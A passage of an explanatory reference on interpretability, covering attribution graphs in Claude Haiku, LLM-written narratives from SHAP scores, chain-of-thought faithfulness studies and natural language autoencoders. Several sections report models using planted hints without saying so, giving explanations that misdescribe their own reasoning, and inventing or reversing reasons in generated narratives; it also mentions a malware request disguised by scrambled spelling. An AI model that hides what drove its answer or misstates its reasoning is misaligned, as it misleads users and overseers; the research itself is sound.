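Several predictions from this story proved correct. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most direct test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

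Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar two-step mechanism in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct without training a substitute. Small sets of the model's own neurons mapped a city to its state, and changing them changed the output. The intermediate step is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

However, Haiku's graph also has direct edges from Dallas features to "Austin" that bypass Texas. The two-step explanation correctly describes one route, but "Haiku answered Austin by working out the state" suggests that it was the only one. Replacing the Texas features with California features shows that the route through the state can determine the answer when researchers change it strongly, but not how much each route contributed to the original answer. To measure the direct route's contribution, they could hold the Texas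 features at their normal values, suppress the Dallas features, and see how far the Austin logit falls.

### Why the model looked where it did

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out why the model drew on one part of the text and not another. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original kind of graph correctly traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but doesn't explain why the model chose B over A or C.

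Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. Attention layers consist of many *heads*, each of which computes a score for how strongly one position (the query) should draw on another (the key). Both positions contain a mixture of features, so the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$\text{score} = \Big(\sum_i q_i \mathbf{u}_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j k_j \mathbf{v}_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} q_i k_j\; \mathbf{u}_i^{\top} W_{QK} \mathbf{v}_j$$

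Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, **u** and **v** are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ contains the head's weights. The sums also include an error term and a constant. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge, so they know which scores are worth explaining.

In the multiple-choice case, the important attention heads attended to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Weakening those features on B and adding them to another option made the model choose that option instead. This explains how the heads selected an answer, but error nodes hid much of how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

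In another case, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow and answered "Yes". Some of its attention heads respond when a property fits the object, and others respond when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had first expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

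The extension has limitations. It uses sparse autoencoders in place of transcoders, so effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. It also explains the score for each position separately, although more attention to one position means less for the others. Researchers still have to look by hand for why the other positions received so little. Backup mechanisms also complicate the tests. In a prompt where the model had to repeat a name, Kamath and colleagues had to alter about 3% to 10% of all heads to change the prediction. When they stopped the other heads from compensating, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

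### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model did. They conclude that there is "almost always more to the mechanism" than they describe. The cases are good evidence that particular mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not of how common those mechanisms are.

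Unexplained error can make it impossible to trace a decision through a graph. Haiku refused a request for malicious software that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity is the reason for the answer. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these features would otherwise have been active. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

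Many of the interventions used unusual strengths. Setting a feature to zero often changed too little, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They had to add the synonym features at about four times their normal activation before Haiku gave a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, and they used six times in the main experiment. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a stronger intervention is needed to make up for the rest. That is plausible, but a result at six times the normal strength is better evidence of what the features can do than of what they did in the original decision.

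The work also takes time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced person can usually understand a graph's overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the tests. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training the transcoder, which comes first, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a model with 9 billion parameters. This much time and computation is reasonable for investigating a worrying behaviour but far too much for explaining every refused loan.

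### When the substitute works differently

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for producing graphs of open models, so other groups can now check the method. The joint review reports that replications on small models reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that researchers had already partly explained. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting date and suppress years before it. The transcoder also had features that promoted later years, but the starting date had little effect on some of these features. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire was unsure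 why, and suggested that a feature may appear to work differently in isolation than it does alongside the others.

Researchers have since extended attribution graphs to models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Gemma-3-4b-it and still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to image generators. Its graphs' predictions had median rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 with the effects of removing features from the original models.

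A more basic criticism is that a transcoder can predict every output correctly while using a different method from the network's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah trained a transcoder on data in which one list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the examples. The transcoder developed a feature for that whole list, although the network has no such feature. This happened because training penalised active features, and memorising the list takes one active feature, whereas computing its absolute values takes three. Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the network's output changes when its input changes slightly, but this has been shown to work only in the toy example.

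Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a computation by skipping steps, because each feature can write to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logic network whose mechanism was known in advance. The transcoder replaced the network's chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections and still matched the network's behaviour. If this happened in Haiku, part of the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin could be a longer route that the transcoder had compressed. This fault hides intermediate steps, so it casts less doubt on the Texas step than on the shortcut.

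Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by tracing the original neurons. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb when the researchers set every other neuron to its average activation. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of the preference. These neurons therefore pass both checks for a short causal story, though on average over sentences built from four templates and not for each decision.

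These 200 neurons are far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that a large model can need for a single token, partly because they explain only why the model preferred "are" to "is", not why it was going to produce a verb at all.

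## Writing a narrative from attribution scores

Tracing internal features takes hours for a single decision, so a bank that has to explain thousands of refusals is more likely to compute attribution scores automatically and have a language model turn them into prose. The result reads like a narrative, but its evidence is a table of scores, which supports very few causal claims.

### From table to story

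*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. A trained model makes a prediction, and SHAP gives each input feature a score. A program then writes a prompt that describes the dataset, explains what SHAP scores are, states the prediction, and lists every feature's value and score. From this prompt, GPT-4 has to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about the features with the largest scores. Plausibility is therefore an explicit requirement, while faithfulness depends on how closely the language model follows the listed values and scores.

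Most studies of this pipeline explain models made of decision trees. The same steps work for a deep network, but any errors in the estimated scores will carry over into the narrative.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, work through a loan application that a model rated a good credit risk:

| Input feature | Value | Score |
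|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 3,632 euros | +0.13 |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 |
| Housing | Rents | −0.04 |
| Purpose | Car | −0.03 |
| Sex | Female | −0.03 |

In their reading, a positive score pushes towards "bad risk". They first turn the table into a list-like description, with one sentence for each row giving the feature's rank, value and score. It is dull to read and adds nothing to the table. Their narrative connects the rows, and most of the connections go beyond the scores:

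| Words in the narrative | What the scores support | What they don't support |
|---|---|---|
| The model "starts by looking at" the credit amount | It has the largest score | The model considered it first |
| "On its own" it pushes towards bad risk | The direction | It would do so alone, since the score is an average over combinations with other features |
| "Against this starting point", age is the "strongest counterweight" | Age has the largest favourable score | Age acted after the credit amount, or in response to it |
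| "Building on that shift", renting "softens the initial financial concern" | Renting has a small favourable score | Its effect depended on age, or changed the effect of the credit amount |
| "In turn", purpose and sex add smaller effects | The sizes and directions | They came next |
| "As a result", these factors outweigh the credit amount | −0.22 against +0.13 | One effect led to another |
| The model "therefore" chose "good" | The five scores add up to −0.09 | This total decided the rating |

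"On its own" can mislead, because low income had a score of +0.4 in the refused loan but would have changed nothing by itself. "Therefore" is unjustified because the table omits the starting point, the average predicted risk. If that average is 0.30 and the cut-off is 0.50, adding 0.13 for the credit amount gives 0.43, which is still a good rating, so the applicant didn't need the features that lowered the risk.

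Even the directions can go wrong. Cedro and Martens also show what several text generators produced from this applicant's scores (with the loan's duration listed in place of its purpose). This is how three of the features come across:

| Text | Credit amount | Age | Renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores | Towards bad | Towards good | Towards good |
| TalkToModel, a fixed template | Towards good | Towards bad | Towards bad |
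| Explingo without sample texts | Towards bad | Towards bad | Towards bad |
| Explingo with rules for narratives | Towards bad | Towards good | Towards bad |
| XAIstories, the method of Martens and colleagues | Towards good | Towards bad | Towards bad |

None of the four gets all three right. The table is probably partly at fault, because a plus sign doesn't show whether it counts for or against the applicant.

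### The case for narratives

Defenders of narratives point out that most people can't use the table. Martens and colleagues gave 68 people questions about credit decisions, half with a SHAP plot and half with a narrative. With the narrative, 83.8% picked the sentence that best summarised the reason for an assessment, compared with 33.8% with the plot. With the narrative, 64.7% also correctly judged how a change in two features would probably affect the decision, compared with 48.5% with the plot. A third comprehension question showed no clear difference. In both conditions, 44.1% said they would make the same decision as the model. The equal agreement doesn't count against narratives, because people can understand a model's decision and still reject it.

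In a separate survey, people without training in data science found the narratives convincing in 93.2% of cases. Data scientists found them convincing in 77.8%, but only 38.9% of them said the narratives made them more confident in their own understanding. Five objected that the narratives rest on assumptions, which one of them called "postulating beyond the facts". A sample narrative in the paper supports this objection. It places a loan applicant in "their own house", although the table lists the applicant as renting. This is a confabulation, a fluent claim that isn't true of the input, and a reader without the table would have no reason to doubt it.

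Cedro and Martens try to define what makes a text a narrative and not a list. Drawing on linguistics and social science, they name four properties: continuous structure, cause-effect mechanisms, linguistic fluency and lexical diversity. Most of their seven measures rely on *perplexity*, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. They record the perplexity *y* after each sentence *x* is added and fit the curve

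$$y(x) = A\,r^{x} + C$$

where a low *r* means that the text quickly becomes predictable as context builds up. Repetition also lowers *r*, so they divide it by the square of some measure of variety or connection. For the loan application, the results are:

| Property | Measure | Better | Narrative | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous structure | Relative rise in perplexity when the sentences are shuffled | Higher | 0.52 | 0.40 |
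| Continuous structure | *r* ÷ (share of distinct word pairs)² | Lower | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Continuous structure | *r* ÷ (share of connectives)² | Lower | 16.55 | 25.10 |
| Cause and effect | *r* ÷ (share of causal markers)² | Lower | 222.57 | Undefined |
| Fluency | (share of distinct word pairs)² ÷ ln(perplexity) | Higher | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Lexical diversity | *r* ÷ (share of distinct words)² | Lower | 0.37 | 0.80 |
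| Lexical diversity | *r* ÷ (share of verbs)² | Lower | 13.87 | 17.58 |

The cause-effect measure counts 19 markers, such as "due to" and "as a result", so a text scores higher for making causal claims, whether or not they are true. Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless text ("the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction") to show that nonsense can score well on older measures. The published figures for this text are 0.94 for distinct word pairs and 17.37 for perplexity. The new fluency formula gives it a score of 0.94² ÷ ln(17.37) = 0.31, the same as the real narrative.

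XAIstories and a variant of it had the best average ranks on six datasets. XAIstories is also one of the two methods that reversed all three directions in the loan example. The measures separate stories from lists, as intended, but Cedro and Martens didn't test whether people understand the higher-scoring texts better.

### Checking the text against the scores

Other checks look for factual mismatches. A language model reads the finished narrative without seeing the scores and records each feature's apparent rank, sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and value. A simple program then compares this record with the table. In an example about a student's exam from *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), the narrative gives 5 instead of 4 for how often the student goes out, presents weekend drinking as a positive influence although its score is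 negative, and swaps the ranks of going out and past failures. If everything else about the four features is right, value and sign accuracy are each 3/4, and rank accuracy is 2/4 because the swap misplaces two features.

He and Martens built these checks into a loop. One language model, the Narrator, writes or revises the text. The Evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values and reports any mismatch. Some versions add a Critic, which spells out the correction, and a Coherence Agent, which suggests how to make the text flow better. They started with 100 narratives on five datasets, chosen from the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, two rounds of revision had these effects:

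| Version | Narratives with a mismatch | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator and Evaluator | 30 → 3 | 0.905 → 0.990 |
| With the Critic | 30 → 9 | 0.905 → 0.960 |
| With the Critic and the Coherence Agent | 30 → 28 | 0.905 → 0.860 |

The Critic's disadvantage is smaller than it appears, because some of the remaining "mismatches" were reading errors by the Evaluator, which had trouble ranking features that a text described as "slight", "minor" or "modest". The Coherence Agent, however, did cause harm. It recommended grouping similar features, which scrambled their ranks, and sometimes reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense. The Narrator also tended to make such reversals without being prompted. In one case, the scores showed that a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the text presented it as a drawback.

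Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how common such errors are and whom they affect. They took 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission, and had five language models explain each one from its three largest SHAP scores. The percentages of correct statements were:

| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank |
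|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

The two small models rank lowest, getting the direction of about one feature in four wrong. Most of their errors are what Van den Bulck and colleagues call *plausible falsehoods*, claims that sound reasonable but contradict the scores. In 86% of all direction errors, the text presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described it that way.

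These errors affect some groups more than others, because some groups are more likely to have the values that trigger them. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. That much experience was found in 53% of women and 26% of men, so GPT-4o mini gave the right sign for the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. A more accurate language model removes this kind of gap, but hiding sex and age from the model doesn't, because the experience itself triggers the error.

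Other disparities came from the race label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants and only 12% of white ones that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure for that group fell to 10%. These disclaimers used up part of a 250-word limit, so applicants who received them learned less about their own applications.

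In a third of the student cases, the three largest scores were all in the student's favour, although the decision went against the student. The two Mistral models then invented weaknesses, such as "challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class. The true explanation was available: the student's strengths had not brought the predicted risk of failing below the 10% cut-off the researchers had set. But a prompt to explain how three features led to a refusal makes that answer hard to give.

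All these checks compare the text with the scores, not with the network. He and Martens explicitly assume that the SHAP explanation is fully faithful to the model. Where it isn't, a narrative can pass every check and still misdescribe the decision. Even when the scores are exact, the checks can't verify causal links. The two loan networks from the start of this reference have identical tables, so the checks rate "the low income counted because the debt was high" the same for both, though it is true of only one. Finding out which one requires testing the networks themselves.

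### Whether narratives help people decide

A narrative that people understand may still not help them judge whether to follow the prediction. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people, who each judged 20 cases. Half the participants guessed whether students would pass a class, and half guessed whether people earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only this prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

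The explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase in the explanation groups seemed to come from cases where the prediction was wrong. About 30% of people beat the AI's accuracy when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups, though that gap could be chance. GPT-4o explained its own predictions without attribution scores, so the experiment is good evidence about how fluent explanations affect people, but only indirect evidence about narratives written from a SHAP table.

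In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to attribution. Participants identified dog breeds using either a Grad-CAM heat map alone or the heat map with a narrative by GPT-4o. The narratives raised confidence without improving accuracy, and people accepted more of the classifier's wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result across several kinds of explanation. Accuracy was 49.8% after people saw the prediction and 48.8% after they saw the explanation, while average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

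The most direct test of SHAP narratives used no people. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stand in for readers of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The narratives came from a pipeline that had scored 4 to 5 out of 5 for text quality. The two models made 2,730 judgments on five tasks. On four of the tasks, the narratives brought no detectable gain in accuracy:

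| Task | Without narratives | With narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast changes if an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |

The placebo was a narrative about a different week. It raised average confidence from 3.81 to 3.90 on a five-point scale, and the real narrative raised it to 3.95. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text makes readers more confident. Their data fit this, but the placebo's effect was small and narrowly missed statistical significance.

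The fifth task produced the clearest result. The researchers corrupted the inputs by making past winter consumption too low and past summer consumption too high, then asked whether each forecast was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of the bad forecasts without a narrative and 15% with one. The narratives described the scores correctly, and this made absurd inputs sound normal. We don't know whether people would be fooled in the same way, and the data come from a single household.

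Defenders can reasonably reply that narratives are no worse than charts and other explanations based on feature scores, which don't usually improve decisions either, as Marusich and colleagues note. A refused applicant needs to find out what counted against them, not outguess the model, and the comprehension results of Martens and colleagues are about that need. Zytek, one of Explingo's developers, says in MIT News that a language model has less opportunity to introduce errors if it only rewords an existing SHAP explanation. The best models now make few sign errors.

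This justifies giving a checked narrative to someone who wants to understand a decision, but not to a loan officer in the hope of better decisions, because the experiments found no such benefit and in some, people accepted more mistakes.

### Wording that the scores can support

Most of the faults above have a remedy in the wording or the prompt:

- Name the outcome and the baseline. "Raised the predicted risk above the model's average" can't be read backwards, whereas "had a positive influence" can.
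- Use verbs of contribution, such as "added" and "lowered". "First noted", "weighed against" and "building on" describe a process that the scores don't show.
- Give ranks and numbers instead of shades of "slightly".
- Keep surprising directions, and don't supply a reason for them. "Young applicants have short credit histories" may be true of the world without being why the model responded to age.
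- If the largest scores favour the person, write that they do, and give the cut-off.
- Keep characteristics such as race out of the prompt. If a statement about their use is needed, put the same one in every letter.
- Place any warning about unusual inputs before the narrative and compute it separately, as Lukassen and colleagues suggest.

By these rules, the applicant's explanation might read:

> The model rated you a good credit risk. Compared with its average prediction, the amount you asked for (3,632 euros) raised your predicted risk by 0.13. Your age lowered it by 0.12, renting your home by 0.04, and the loan's purpose and your recorded sex by 0.03 each. Together, these five entries lowered it by 0.09.

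This text has no causal markers, so Cedro and Martens's cause-effect measure would be undefined for it. It also clearly shows that the model used the applicant's sex, which could be easy to miss in a smoother story. To add a "because", the explainer needs evidence beyond the individual scores, such as the interaction scores that distinguished the two loan networks.

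## Explanations in a language model's own words

When a language model makes a decision, people can ask it for its reasons instead of reading a table of scores. The answer can be fluent but describe a process that never took place, like Haiku's account of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59. Researchers have therefore also trained models to report the results of experiments on their own computation, and trained separate models to describe activations in words. These methods all produce ordinary sentences, but they rely on different evidence.

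### Reasons that leave out the hint

Many language models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether this text includes what drives the answer by planting cues in the prompts, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that the models acted on the cues without referring to them. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, also often left out hints that had changed their answers.

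More recent results vary widely between models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with misleading hints, and analysed the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. These models produce a long reasoning text and a separate answer for the user. In 55.4% of the cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. The figure was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so with some models a user who reads only the answer will almost never learn about the hint. The cases were selected by the answer given, without comparison to a run without the hint, so they probably include some in which the model would have picked the same wrong option anyway.

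A model can mention a hint without admitting that it used it, so *Lie to Me* (2026) had three language models judge whether the hint was "load-bearing" in the reasoning. If a model mentions the hint only to dismiss it or check it independently, its reasoning doesn't count as faithful. This is a better standard than searching for the word "hint", but the judges received only 4,000 characters of each reasoning text, so they could miss a hint that became important later.

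### Reasons that help predict the next answer

A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to related questions. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in a 60-year-old and cites the patient's age. The observer, which is another language model, has to predict the diagnosis for a similar patient aged 45, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

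$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs came from real records that differed in one or two entries. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with gains from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

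An explanation can pass this test and fail a hint test. For example, a model might diagnose heart disease whenever at least two of three things are present: an age over 50, high cholesterol, and a note in the prompt from a doctor who suspects heart disease. A patient is 60 and has normal cholesterol, and the prompt includes the note. The model diagnoses heart disease and explains that the patient is over 50. An observer who reads this explanation will correctly predict that the diagnosis would change if the patient were 45, but will wrongly predict that it would stay the same without the note. The explanation includes one real cause and omits another, so whether it passes depends on which cause the test changes.

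Mayne and colleagues consider hint tests outdated because planted cues now seldom mislead strong models. That may be true of the best proprietary models, but in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Qwen3.5-27B alone gave the hinted wrong answer 1,324 times. Hint tests also check for the kind of cause that a model's developers would most want to know about, whereas the prediction test changes only ordinary entries such as age and income.

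Part of the gain could come from any sensible explanation, whether or not it reflects the model's own process. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
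| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues stress that a model's own explanations always do better than another model's, which they take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the table also shows that another model's explanation provides about nine tenths of the gain, so the observer mostly learns how a competent model would judge such a case.

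Another way to check a model's stated reasons is to test whether its answer and its explanation depend on the same parts of the prompt. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* scores each word of the prompt for its contribution to the answer and its contribution to the explanation, then compares the two rankings. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation was 0.18 when words were scored with LIME and 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients. Training the model to prefer its better-matched explanations improved the agreement, even on other sets of questions. However, the improvement didn't carry over from one attribution method to the other, so it is doubtful that the model became more faithful in general.

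### Training a model to report on itself

A model can also be trained to describe its own computation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this on three tasks, using the results of interpretability methods as the correct answers:

- *Feature description*: what kind of text activates a given internal feature? The correct answers were existing labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder.
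- *Activation patching*: how would the output change if an activation were replaced with one from another sentence? For example, the model completes "Paris is the capital of" after the researchers insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of". They ran each experiment to get the answer.
- *Input ablation*: how would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint "Hint: B"? Here too, they ran the model both ways.

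The measured outcomes are better evidence than the feature labels, which are guesses. By one measure, the trained model's descriptions predicted a feature's activations slightly better than the labels it was trained on did.

In each task, Li and colleagues compared a model trained to explain itself with another model trained on the same data. The target was Llama-3.1-8B for the first task and Qwen3-8B for the other two:

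| Task and measure | Target, trained | Other model, trained | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description, similarity to the label (0–100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Activation patching, exactly right | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Input ablation, exactly right | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training works. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but the answer changed in about half of cases. Because training changes the model, the trained model is, strictly speaking, describing the original model rather than itself.

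Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two columns partly to *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outsider lacks. The feature task is weak evidence for this because the researchers feed the feature's direction straight into the explaining model, which gives any model with similar activations an advantage. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 77.0, as good as the target itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B rose from 63.9 to 74.1 after the researchers trained a translation between the two activation spaces. The hint task avoids this problem because the explaining model receives only text. But Llama also had to predict what Qwen would answer without help, which depends partly on identifying the questions Qwen gets wrong.

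Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for privileged access in behaviour that nobody had planted. An automated investigator finds odd responses to real prompts, edits the prompts and measures the effect. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 responses, claiming that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9 when it returns 2 to 11. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model, and renaming them "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30 responses.

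The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on hint questions, which were not in the training data. However, when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8 also did about as well as the trained models, with only the transcript and no training on the target. These results, and the small differences that Mayne and colleagues found, suggest that self-knowledge adds little to what a good observer can work out from a model's behaviour.

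Predicting the effect of a given edit is also easier than explaining a model's behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, the results helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

### A second model that reads activations

Researchers can also train a second model to read the first model's activations, rather than rely on the first model's own account. One such model, an *activation oracle*, answers questions about the activations, such as "What language is this text in?" It learns from conversations in which the answer is known, for example because the prompt told the assistant to talk about quantum mechanics. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues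 (2026) trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented answers, and a question gives them something to build an invented answer around. Asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated story about a memorable brand name.

Their main proposal, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), needs neither questions nor known answers. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

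1. The *verbaliser* receives one activation **h** in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a description *z* of a few short paragraphs.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only *z* and tries to produce the original activation.

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)$ as close to **h** as possible. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

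$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so training begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both parts on these guesses typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions and penalises it for drifting too far from its initial style. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

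### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting activations to Opus's activation at the line break. With a strong enough change, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

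This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The test is good evidence that the description captured something the model uses to choose a rhyme, but the reconstruction could not fully replace the real activation.

Adding a "mouse" direction might also make the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this objection. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, Opus gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit mentioned no particular number. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation with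 the choice, but point out that it doesn't show whether the activation represents a belief about rewards, the wording of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The edit could have the same effect in all three cases.

Descriptions also contain confabulations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which an NLA's description attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are true more often than claims about details, and that claims are more reliable when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

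### Good reconstructions from false sentences

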